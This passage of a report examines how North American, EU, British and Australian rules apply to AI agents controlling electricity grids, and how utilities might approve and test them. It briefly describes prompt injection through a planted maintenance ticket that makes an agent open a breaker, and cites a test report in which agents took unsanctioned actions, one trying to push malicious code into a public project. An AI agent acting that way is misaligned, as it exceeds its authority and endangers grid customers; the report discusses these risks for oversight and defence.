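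### CIP-005 and CIP-007: networks and accounts

CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter, a boundary around the network that contains BES Cyber Systems. Traffic may cross it only at identified access points. The utility must block everything by default and record a reason for each connection it allows.

This rule suits AI agents because it covers all traffic, whether a person or a program starts it. If an agent inside the perimeter needs a weather service outside, the utility has to allow that connection and record the reason. Unrestricted internet access for an agent would be very hard to justify. Ampyx Cyber reports that NERC's 2027 plan adds this requirement to its audit priorities.

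The rules on remote access fit AI systems less well. A person who connects from outside must go through an intermediate system, a separate computer that keeps their own machine from reaching the protected network directly. The connection also needs encryption and multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a physical token. But NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates and excludes communication between systems.

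The multi-factor rule clearly covers an engineer who logs in from home to use an agent inside the perimeter. An agent on the business network that fetches line loadings every five minutes appears to be system-to-system communication, so the rule would not apply to it. The answer is less clear when an engineer asks an agent on the business network to relieve an overload, and the agent logs in to SCADA and takes twenty steps that the engineer never specified. A utility could argue either way about whether that session is interactive, but the cautious course is to treat it as interactive and send it through the intermediate system.

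The exclusion helps vendors less. CIP-005 requires the utility to be able to identify and disable active vendor sessions, expressly including system-to-system access. So a utility must be able to cut off a vendor's agent that connects on its own, but the standard does not require multi-factor authentication for it.

CIP-007 covers accounts and passwords. A password must have at least eight characters, or as many as the device supports, if it is the only thing an interactive user needs to log in, and the utility must change it at least every 15 months. An agent normally logs in with a certificate or key and isn't an interactive user in the ordinary sense, so its key could stay the same for years without breaking the password rule, even though a stolen key can do as much damage as a stolen password.

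Other parts of CIP-007 are more useful here because they require the utility to inventory generic accounts, name the individuals who may use each shared account, and log successful and failed logins. If an agent shares an account with six engineers, the utility can comply by listing the six. The log then shows a login at 14:05, but an investigator can't tell from it whether an engineer or the agent opened the breaker. Giving the agent its own account would solve this, but the password rules don't require it.

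### CIP-011, CIP-013 and CIP-015: information, suppliers and monitoring

CIP-011 requires the utility to identify BES Cyber System Information and protect its confidentiality. A device name on its own does not count as such information, but a diagram that shows how to reach the device from outside may. An agent can copy this information into its prompts, its conversation logs and the document index it searches. The utility would have to show that it protects these copies as well as the original.

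A model trained on a utility's network diagrams may later reproduce parts of them, even after the utility deletes the diagrams. The standard does not mention models, but it requires the utility to prevent unauthorized retrieval of protected information from equipment before discarding or reusing it. It is therefore safest to treat the trained model file as protected information and erase it too.

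CIP-013 requires the utility to have a plan for assessing the risks of what it buys from suppliers. The plan must cover matters such as security incidents at the vendor, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, and checks that software is authentic and unaltered. The last check is simple for a model that runs on the utility's own servers, because a digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the vendor released, though not whether the model makes sound switching decisions.

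Disclosing vulnerabilities also helps less with language models than with ordinary software. A vendor can report a flaw in a firewall and issue a patch, but no single patch removes prompt injection, which is a general weakness of language models. Disclosing it in every contract would not make the utility safer. The utility can meet CIP-013 by having a sound plan and following it, since the standard excludes the vendor's actual performance under the contract.

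CIP-015 will require the utility to collect data on network traffic inside the perimeter, where an intruder or a misbehaving agent may already be, and to detect and evaluate unusual activity. MRO (2026), the regional entity for much of the central US, notes that FERC approved the standard in June 2025 and also directed NERC to extend the monitoring to access control systems outside the perimeter. Control centers have until October 2028 to comply.

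For the switching agent, this could reveal that its server has begun to contact relays it had never contacted before. It probably would not reveal a normal command sent at the wrong moment, as in the example of the two parallel lines. The utility in that example could have complied with all of these standards, because they are security rules and none requires it to check whether a command is safe for the grid at that moment.

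### Can the model run in the cloud?

Many of the strongest language models run only on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. FERC staff said in 2025 that the CIP standards in force "simply do not contemplate" cloud services. A utility's options depend on what it wants the model to do.

Utilities can store or analyze BES Cyber System Information in the cloud. FERC staff found that companies generally had policies and controls for this, and NERC has endorsed guidance on how to comply. The utility must still control who can obtain and use the information, and with a hosted model those people may include the provider's staff.

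Staff considered it unlikely that a utility running a medium- or high-impact function in the cloud could currently show compliance, because it cannot confirm background checks on the cloud provider's employees under CIP-004. It also often cannot record the exact configuration of the provider's machines under CIP-010, and the provider is unlikely to let it probe them for weaknesses. During the 2025 audits, staff found one company that ran its physical access system as a cloud service and another that used a cloud service for multi-factor authentication. Neither could demonstrate compliance with the two standards, and neither had a written agreement on who was responsible for which controls.

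These were conventional services that support access control. The case would be even harder if a hosted model chose switching actions and a local program carried them out automatically. The utility could argue that the model only produces text and that the local program, which runs on compliant equipment, sends the command. But the 15-minute test covers misuse of a device, and an attacker who controlled the model's server would in effect control the breakers. The utility's argument is stronger if a person or an independent check can reject each action. Neither FERC nor NERC appears to have ruled on this argument.

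Low-impact systems can use the cloud because fewer requirements apply to them, but their rating can change. Suppose a company uses a hosted model to dispatch 1,400 megawatts of plants from one control center, then buys another 150 megawatts. The total is now above the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so the control center becomes medium impact and the company can no longer show that its use of the hosted model is compliant. FERC staff reported cases of this kind and also warned that some vendors call their cloud services "CIP compliant" when the services meet only part of the standards.

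NERC's Project 2023-09, Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services, is meant to fix these difficulties. In October 2025, FERC staff expected them to last until NERC finished the project and FERC approved the result. NERC's 2027 plan gives cloud storage of system information more prominence but still lists CIP-004-7 and CIP-010-4, the versions that caused the difficulties. The virtualization standards don't solve the problem either, because a utility that rents a virtual machine still doesn't control the provider's staff or hardware.

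For now, the rules push utilities toward models they can run on their own servers, and ERCOT has complained that security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. A local model is easier to inspect and keep unchanged, but the utility has to maintain it and may have to accept a less capable one. Nobody has shown whether local or cloud models lead to fewer harmful commands.

### What the standards leave out

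Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to homes and most businesses. The CIP standards therefore usually do not apply to an AI controller that adjusts voltage on a suburban line, though state regulators may impose their own requirements. One exception is that CIP-002 covers automatic schemes that disconnect customers to protect the wider grid, if one control system can shed 300 megawatts or more.

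Most small generators are also outside the bulk electric system. A generating unit generally belongs to it if the unit connects at 100 kilovolts or above and either exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes itself or is part of a plant that exceeds 75 megavolt-amperes. Solar, wind and battery plants usually qualify only if their total capacity at a common connection point exceeds 75 megavolt-amperes. NERC now also registers owners of some smaller inverter-based plants, starting at 20 megavolt-amperes and 60 kilovolts, but those plants remain outside the bulk electric system and so don't meet the definition that CIP-002 relies on.

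As FERC staff insist, small resources can still count toward the 1,500-megawatt threshold when a company controls them from the same center as its larger plants. A company that controls only small resources appears to fall outside the CIP standards, because NERC defines a control center by its control of the bulk electric system. An aggregator could use AI to dispatch 2,000 megawatts of home batteries, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, without any CIP duty. A single bad command to all of them could disturb the grid as much as a mistake at a large power station. This is probably the most serious gap in the standards' coverage, and it grows as homes add batteries.

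Some plants are outside the rules only because their owners failed to register them. Ampyx Cyber reports that one company in the 2026 audits had operated above the bulk electric system threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. It had been waiting for every phase of the project to finish.

Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and have only basic protection. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) strengthens that protection because a coordinated attack on many small sites could do more harm than an attack on any one of them. The new standard requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login information in transit and detect malicious communications. Two members of the public objected that detection without a duty to respond gives attackers time to spread. FERC declined to add such a duty, noting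 that utilities must already have incident response plans for these sites. The authentication rule also refers to "users", so the question of whether an AI agent counts as a user will arise again at thousands of smaller sites. The order took effect in May 2026, but NERC's 2027 plan still lists the earlier CIP-003-9.

NERC told FERC that its CIP Roadmap, published in January 2026, would evaluate the standards against new risks, including AI and cloud use. The results are meant to help NERC decide whether to start studies, write guidance or develop new standards. Even if NERC drafted a standard on AI agents straight away, approval would take time. FERC took 15 months to approve CIP-003-11, which NERC submitted in December 2024.

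## What do European, British and Australian rules require?

Unlike North America, the European Union has a law specifically for AI. The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, and one high-risk category covers electricity supply. But those duties start only in December 2027, and many grid tools will probably fall outside them. For now, the main rules for European utilities are cybersecurity laws, as they are for utilities in Great Britain and Australia.

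### When a grid component is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are listed because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale, according to *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An AI component used on the grid is therefore high-risk under point 2 only if it is a safety component.

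The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that term in July 2026. A component can qualify because it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. It can also qualify because its failure may endanger them, whatever its purpose.

The Omnibus also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, service efficiency, automation and similar functions. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. Without this override, a provider could avoid the rules by calling a voltage controller an energy-saving tool, because the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides its intended purpose. The override doesn't mention property, so it is unclear whether it covers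 an optimization tool that could destroy a transformer but hurt nobody.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. To qualify, a component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting danger, limiting damage or supervising another safety system. A backup that would prevent the harm counts against a high-risk classification. The guidelines exclude safety components in nuclear energy production and tools used solely for cybersecurity.

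The draft also limits the category to companies that a member state has identified as critical under the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. These may include aggregators and storage companies as well as network operators. The AI Act could therefore cover a company that dispatches thousands of home batteries, although the North American standards appear to miss such companies. A vendor may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because that status can be confidential. The Commission says a utility can demand a compliant product in its contract without revealing its status.

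Lawyers disagree about how much the high-risk category covers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it "a narrow gateway", while Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, written for energy executives, says their AI systems are often high-risk. The guidelines support the narrow reading, but the European Commission published them in May 2026, before the final Omnibus text, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page still called them a draft in September. They are not binding, although authorities will start from them, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. A utility should not rely on an exclusion in the draft if the component's failure could injure someone, because the Act takes precedence.

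### A forecast, a recommender and a voltage controller

Load forecasting is the easiest case to classify. The draft guidelines place it outside the category because other systems handle the core safety functions. They also exclude a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability but sees no direct link between the tool and any resulting harm.

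In the Commission's example, however, a person supervises the tool and its forecasts support planning, much as with Elia's published forecasts. In automated Nordic balancing, no operator intervenes between the forecast and the power plants. If a machine-learning model produced that forecast, its link to possible harm would be much more direct.

A switching recommender is harder to classify because the guidelines treat two very similar tools differently. They classify a tool as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it warns the control center of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads in time. The Commission excludes the second tool because it is only one of several precautions and doesn't act by itself.

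On that reasoning, a program like TenneT's GridOptions, which only advises operators while relays protect the lines, is probably not high-risk, but a recommender that provides the only warning before a line overheats probably is. The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a person's assessment. A provider that uses this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

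The guidelines have no example of an automatic voltage controller. In their closest example, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but AI that only analyzes traffic flow is not. A controller meant to keep voltage within safe limits is comparable to the traffic-light system, since excessive voltage can damage equipment and customers' appliances. If its only stated purpose is to reduce energy losses, the optimization exclusion applies unless its failure would endanger people. Independent relays that disconnect the line before damage occurs would also weaken the case for high-risk status.

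Recital 55 offers providers another argument. It describes safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and a grid cannot function without voltage control. It would be strange if a component escaped the safety rules by being indispensable, so this is a weak basis for a compliance decision. Of the three components, the voltage controller is the most likely to be high-risk, and a utility should plan on that basis unless it can show that other equipment would catch every harmful setting. (A controller whose engineers wrote all its rules by hand is generally not an AI system under the Act at all.)

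### The duties, and who has them

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system, in this case the utility.

| Subject | Provider | Utility as deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk |
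| Logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | State how accurate the system is, and protect it against errors, poisoned training data and manipulated inputs | Make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative |

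For critical infrastructure, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside certifier, so the Act relies heavily on the provider's honesty and competence before a system reaches the grid. Afterwards, the provider must report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it.

A utility that builds its own controller is both provider and deployer. A utility can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a system it bought. Suppose a utility buys an office assistant built on a language model and connects it to SCADA to prevent overloads. If the new use is high-risk, the utility takes over the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about how it fails.

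The Omnibus strengthens the utility's position in this situation by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors have an incentive to include that statement in their standard terms, so a utility should settle whether it will apply before buying.

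The Omnibus also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or other parts. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even if they are published openly.

### What the Omnibus changed about timing

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that is high-risk because it belongs to certain regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

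Systems already on the market by the first date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A single unit is enough to exempt the whole product line, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one voltage controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

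This spares utilities from replacing equipment that works, but it also rewards vendors for selling early and not changing the design. However, a machine-learning model may need retraining to correct drift, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. If authorities decided it did, an operator might keep an outdated model to preserve its exemption, which would make the grid less safe.

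Two other changes affect utilities. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The duty to train staff, which has applied since February 2025 even to users of a simple load forecast, is now weaker. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

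### The cybersecurity law that already applies

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers most medium-sized and large electricity companies, including distribution operators, producers and aggregators. Member states had to turn it into national law by October 2024, and many were late, so the exact duties and penalties vary by country. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026, but the 2022 duties remain the baseline until the EU adopts changes.

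NIS2 requires security measures proportionate to the risk, including access control, an inventory of assets, business continuity, and multi-factor authentication where appropriate. Companies also have to consider the security practices and specific weaknesses of their direct suppliers, which would include the vendor of an AI agent. The directive does not limit access control to human users, so it avoids some of the problems that AI agents cause under the North American CIP standards, but it is less detailed. For example, it does not explicitly forbid a utility from letting an agent use an engineer's account, although the utility would have trouble calling this proportionate.

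After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident does not have to involve an attacker. If an agent's faulty software made a control system unavailable and disrupted supply, the company would probably have to report it.

Under the EU's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, in force since June 2024, national authorities use an index of potential impact to identify companies whose systems could disrupt these flows if attacked. These companies must assess their risks and apply minimum controls to their high-impact systems and stricter controls to the most critical ones.

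The code's supplier controls include background checks on vendor staff who can reach critical equipment, limits on the vendor's access, and security updates throughout the product's life. These controls suit AI vendors quite well, since a vendor's engineers may be able to change a model remotely. But the code takes effect in stages because its detailed controls depend on European and regional risk assessments.

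The code also requires a company to share information on a reportable cyberattack within four hours of establishing that it is reportable. This deadline is shorter than the one in NIS2, but the duty covers fewer kinds of incident. If an attacker plants an instruction in a maintenance ticket and an agent opens a breaker as a result, the company may have to report under both laws. If the agent opens the same breaker because it misread a genuine ticket, the company has no cyberattack to report under the code, even though customers still lose power.

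### Great Britain: guidance without a separate AI law

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second edition, is the main AI document for British energy companies. Ofgem, which regulates the energy markets and networks of England, Scotland and Wales, describes the guidance as good practice that supplements existing rules, and considers those rules adequate for AI. Departing from the guidance is not in itself illegal, but companies must still meet their license conditions. Electricity companies that count as operators of essential services also have security and incident-reporting duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. A company that ignored the guidance and then had an accident would probably find it harder to show that it had managed the risk properly.

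In its guidance, Ofgem accepts that engineers may be unable to determine how uncertain an AI component's output is, and concludes that the surrounding system must provide much of the reliability. For a voltage controller, that could mean a conventional protective device that limits damage, or a digital twin that reveals when the controller's behavior starts to drift. Ofgem also warns that staff may lose skills once AI takes over a task, and that people who oversee AI may trust it too much or too little.

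Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, objected even to this non-binding approach. It complained that the draft of the first edition was too prescriptive and wanted "should be" changed to "could be". One of its examples was the expectation that companies appoint an AI officer. The current edition only asks companies to consider the benefits of appointing one. The softer wording suits a small supplier with one chatbot, but it gives a network operator no minimum standard for an AI agent that can switch lines.

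The second edition, published in May 2026, adds a practice on explaining AI decisions and recording their basis. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which reports findings from a forum on regulatory questions, goes further for major investment decisions, stating that companies should not rely on a recommendation they cannot explain or challenge. Ofgem has not set the same condition for real-time control, where a wrong recommendation could do harm much sooner.

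### Australia: duties for critical assets

Australia has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws. The most important of these for utilities is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. It covers electricity networks that serve at least 100,000 customers and generators critical to the grid, including those of 30 megawatts or more connected to a wholesale market.

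The company responsible for such an asset needs a written program for managing cyber, personnel, supply-chain and physical hazards, and its board has to approve an annual report on it. The rules mention remote access to control systems and the storage or processing of sensitive operational information outside Australia. A language model that runs on a foreign server and sends commands to a substation would raise both concerns. The rules don't ban this, but the company has to reduce the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

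The personnel rules have the same gap as CIP-004 in North America. They require companies to assess the suitability of critical workers before giving them access to critical components, but they define those workers as individuals. An AI agent with the same access is not an individual, so the company has to deal with it under cyber and supply-chain hazards instead. Companies must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if it has a lesser but relevant impact.

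The Australian Energy Sector Cyber Security Framework provides the practical detail. The Australian Energy Market Operator developed it with industry and government, and companies use it to assess their own security against three increasingly demanding profiles. The framework is voluntary, but the rules under the 2018 Act require companies to follow one of several recognized frameworks or an equivalent, and meeting this framework's lowest profile is one way to comply. British law has no similar rule for Ofgem's AI guidance.

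### Purpose against equipment

Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a component depends mainly on what it is for and what its failure could do. How the CIP standards apply depends on the equipment the component runs on or can affect, while NIS2 and the Australian law apply to a company or asset and cover the systems it relies on. The same component can therefore be subject to strict rules under one approach and almost none under another.

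| AI component | AI Act high-risk duties | Rules based on equipment or operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand forecast on a server next to SCADA | Normally none | CIP protects the server much like its neighbors; NIS2 and the Australian law cover it through the utility's general security duties |
| Model that looks only for network intruders | None, because its purpose is solely cybersecurity | CIP covers it because it monitors access to critical systems |
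| Voltage controller on a suburban line | Likely, if the utility is a critical entity | CIP usually does not apply; NIS2 and the Australian law apply if the distribution company is large enough |

An international utility therefore has to record each AI component's purpose and connections, and review the legal position when either changes. If engineers move a forecasting server onto the control network, the utility takes on more CIP duties for it, but the server's status under the AI Act stays the same. If a vendor starts selling its loss-reduction software as protection against dangerous voltages, the software may become high-risk in Europe even if its code and connections stay the same.

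## How should an AI component be approved, tested and updated?

The AI Act and the CIP standards set duties, but neither includes a step-by-step procedure for utilities to decide when an AI component is ready to act on the grid. The closest thing to one is the joint guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and does not change any legal duty.

The guidance has four principles. Utilities should understand AI and its risks, decide whether it suits the intended use, set up governance and testing, and build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the system. Under the second principle, they should first check whether an established technology already meets the need.

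The guidance is general because it covers all critical infrastructure, from dams to factories. In its one detailed example, the fictional model that predicts generator failures has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Those targets measure the model's benefit, but the example includes no figure for how many failures it may miss. CISA also concedes that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. A utility therefore has to set its own pass marks.

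### An approval path

The table below arranges CISA's advice as a sequence and adds a veto at each step. Both the sequence and the vetoes are additions to the guidance, which calls for senior leaders, engineers and security teams to be involved but does not specify which of them can stop a project.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business case | Comparison with the best conventional alternative on the utility's own data | Head of operations |
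| Named owner | One person's written acceptance, with authority to switch the component off | The proposed owner |
| Hazard analysis | List of harmful outputs and what would limit the damage from each | Protection or safety engineer |
| Supplier terms | Signed contract covering components, data use, notice of changes and an off switch | Purchasing and security staff |
| Offline tests | Results on data and faults that the developer has not seen | An engineer who did not build or choose the component |
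| Shadow running | Log of what the component would have done, with disagreements explained | Control-room staff |
| Limited authority | Results on a small part of the grid within narrow limits | Owner and control-room staff |
| Review | Performance against thresholds set beforehand | Owner, with permission lapsing unless renewed |

The inexpensive steps come first, so that the utility can reject a weak proposal before paying for tests. With eight steps at which it can reject a component, the utility may also block a good controller and keep the faults of the old one. The effort should therefore depend on the component's authority level. A load forecast that only informs planners needs little more than a business case, an owner and a comparison with past demand, while an agent that switches lines by itself needs all eight steps.

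### One controller from proposal to operation

Consider a suburban line in the US where rooftop solar pushes up the voltage at midday. A utility wants an AI controller to adjust the line's voltage regulator, a transformer whose output moves in small steps. Customers should receive between 114 and 126 volts. (The performance figures in this example are invented.)

**Business case.** With the present controller, some customers are above the limit for 200 hours a year. Engineers first simulate new settings for that controller and find that these would cut the figure to 60 hours. The AI would cut it to 40. The AI therefore contributes only 20 hours of improvement, although the supplier will advertise 160. The utility has to decide whether those 20 hours justify a model that engineers must monitor for years. It might still go ahead if it expects much more solar on the line.

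**Each AI component should have one named owner.** This goes further than CISA's recommendation of clear roles for everyone involved, which is partly meant to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. Without a single owner, the data team that trained the model may assume that the control room is watching it, while the control room assumes that the data team is. The owner should work in operations rather than for the supplier, which has an interest in keeping its product switched on.

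**Hazard analysis.** The controller could set the voltage too high or too low, wear out the regulator by moving it too often, or act on readings from a frozen sensor. For each case, engineers ask what would limit the damage if the AI were as wrong as possible. A typical regulator step changes the voltage by about 0.75 volts. If conventional logic outside the model allows only one step every ten minutes, and customers start at 122 volts, the controller needs six wrong steps to exceed 126 volts. The sixth comes 50 minutes after the first, which leaves time for an alarm to sound and an operator to respond. The limit also prevents the controller from responding to voltage changes from a passing cloud, so some short swings will remain.

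**Supplier terms.** CISA suggests asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product, and for details of where any AI model runs. The list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so it doesn't have to describe the training data. The contract should also specify whether the supplier may train on the utility's measurements and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

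Two of CISA's other terms are particularly useful for a controller. The supplier should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if no security flaw is involved. The utility should also be able to disable the AI features itself, and it will hesitate to do so if that stops the regulator's ordinary functions. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, but it can still refuse to buy.

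**Offline tests.** CISA recommends starting on simple test systems, where trials are quick, and moving later to realistic ones with real hardware attached. The simplest test of the voltage controller replays a year of recorded measurements, but the recorded voltages reflect the old controller's actions and don't change in response to the AI's commands. Engineers also need a simulated line that responds to each command, and later a physical regulator control connected to that simulation. The tests should include a lost connection, a frozen sensor, and a switching operation that feeds the line from its other end, because reversing the feed can make a normally correct adjustment harmful.

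Tests of language-model agents also need to be strongly isolated from live equipment. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The runs tested cyber skills, so the rate does not apply to voltage control, but a forgotten link between a test network and live SCADA would be dangerous with any agent.

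During **shadow running**, the controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but these are not carried out. Engineers concentrate on the moments when it disagrees with the existing controller, since agreement with a mediocre controller proves little. The trial should include sunny spring days with low demand and winter evenings with high demand. Someone also needs to be assigned to compare the two controllers' commands, because the trial produces no evidence if nobody reads the log. Swissgrid's control-room staff, for example, hardly used the Optimizer while it only gave advice.

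**Limited authority and review.** Shadow running cannot show how the line responds to the AI's commands, so the final evidence must come from real operation. For the first weeks, operators approve each step. The AI controller may then act alone on this line only, within 116 to 124 volts. The utility decides beforehand which results would justify a wider range or a second line, and which would return control to the conventional controller. After a year, the owner compares the result with the promised 20 hours. If the AI has not delivered them, the utility should remove it even if it has done no harm.

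### General frameworks and an electricity-specific one

Utilities can also draw on published frameworks. Once a utility has decided that AI is the best solution, CISA recommends the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The others covered below are two international standards and a framework written for the electric sector.

| Framework | What it provides | What it leaves open for the voltage controller |
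| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary method for governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of any AI | Which risks matter on this line, and how small they must be |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for a company's AI management system, which an auditor can certify | Whether this controller works |
| IEC 62443 | Security requirements for industrial control systems, including the division of networks into zones | Whether a model that nobody has tampered with makes good decisions |
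| AAIGF-E | 111 controls for AI in the bulk electric system | Whether the controls reduce failures in practice |

The general frameworks complement each other. A utility could hold an ISO certificate for AI management and still approve a poor controller, because the certificate covers only the company's procedures.

Suhail Ahmad Rana, a specialist in industrial cybersecurity, published the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) in April 2026 on SSRN, a repository that does not require peer review. *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* describes the framework as an overlay on the CIP standards, not a replacement. Rana groups its controls into 11 risk domains and maps them to CIP, the three general frameworks above and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. Rana proposes the framework on the grounds that no mandatory standard governs model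 integrity, drift detection or the influence of AI output on operators, which is a fair description of the CIP standards.

The framework appears untested in a working utility. Rana offers pilot assessments but reports no completed one. A second paper, from May 2026, uses the framework's controls to find gaps in CIP. That comparison can show where the two lists differ, but it is not evidence that a utility with all 111 controls would have fewer accidents. The framework also targets the bulk electric system, so the suburban voltage controller falls outside its scope. For now, it is most useful as a checklist for a large transmission company that already has a CIP program.

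### What tests exist for grid agents

Researchers published several tests of language-model agents on power-system tasks in 2026. The most informative, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a search problem that grid planners know well. On a standard test grid with 39 nodes, the agent had to find the pairs of branches (lines or transformers) whose simultaneous loss would cause the worst overloads. The grid has 46 branches, which make 1,035 pairs. The agent could run an exact check on only 80 pairs before reporting the 20 worst.

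The researchers calculated all 1,035 results beforehand and kept them hidden. Their main score gives credit only for outages that the agent both checked and reported:

score = |reported ∩ checked ∩ true worst 20| / 20

An agent gets no credit for naming a dangerous pair by guesswork, which is sensible because another engineer has to audit the work. Each agent worked on eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation. The second column below gives the average score, and the third compares the worst outage each method checked with the true worst outage, by severity.

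| Method | Worst 20 found and reported | Severity of worst outage found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule: check pairs of heavily loaded branches first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

The simple rule beat every language model, although the models could have used the same ranking as a tool. GPT-5.5's 96% was only slightly better than the 93% reached by random choice. Qwen3.5 apparently only checked the top of a ready-made list, while Command-R found some severe outages but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. No language model tried to reduce the overloads, even though a tool for changing power plants' output was available. A scripted method that used that tool cut the severity of the 20 worst outages by about 8%.

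These results support CISA's advice to consider simpler technology first, at least for this task. They don't cover voltage control, because the calculation leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, the part of the flow that most affects voltage. As Xia points out, the benchmark also never falsifies the data the agent sees.

A companion study, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), looked at the seconds after a disturbance. It gave agents a computer model of a solar plant whose control settings were far too aggressive. Agents had up to five attempts to make the model pass eight tests by changing four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. The task was narrow because the researchers had already identified the four settings to change.

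In the second task, agents estimated which of ten short circuits were most dangerous, simulated three of them and proposed countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every run, and a small Qwen model completed none. A run counted as a success if the agent finished all the stages within the rules, even if it ranked the short circuits badly, so the success rates are a poor measure of engineering judgment.

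Even ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, because an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs would still have a better than 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* repeated its runs, but *RestoreBench* (2026), which tested seven language models on grid calculations that fail to reach a solution, ran each configuration only once because a single round already cost about $978 in model fees. That is roughly $140 per model, so a utility about to connect one model could repeat the test ten times for around $1,400, and it does not have the same reason to economize as researchers comparing many models.

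Two further benchmarks show how hard it is to make such tests realistic. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial operating records because real ones are confidential. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 families of tasks, from protection to forecasting, but it scores answers with simplified programs instead of full grid simulators. The best agents already score near the maximum on its compact version, which makes it hard to tell which of them is better.

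The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. CESER (2026) launched the first, Mjölnir, in April. Users upload an AI model and attack it to learn how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract private data. The voltage controller would be a natural candidate for these tests. CESER (2026) announced the second, Stormbreaker, in July. It is for language models and agents in OT.

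Benchmarks usually compare models while keeping everything else fixed, but an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker addresses this weakness by letting users change one of these at a time and measure the effect. Users can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails, which suits utilities well because it shows the agent's limits. But CESER's announcements contain no results for either testbed, and its examples for Stormbreaker concern cyber defense and attack more than switching or dispatch. Utilities cannot yet use published results from either testbed to judge whether an agent is ready for a control room.

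### Why a good average says little about emergencies

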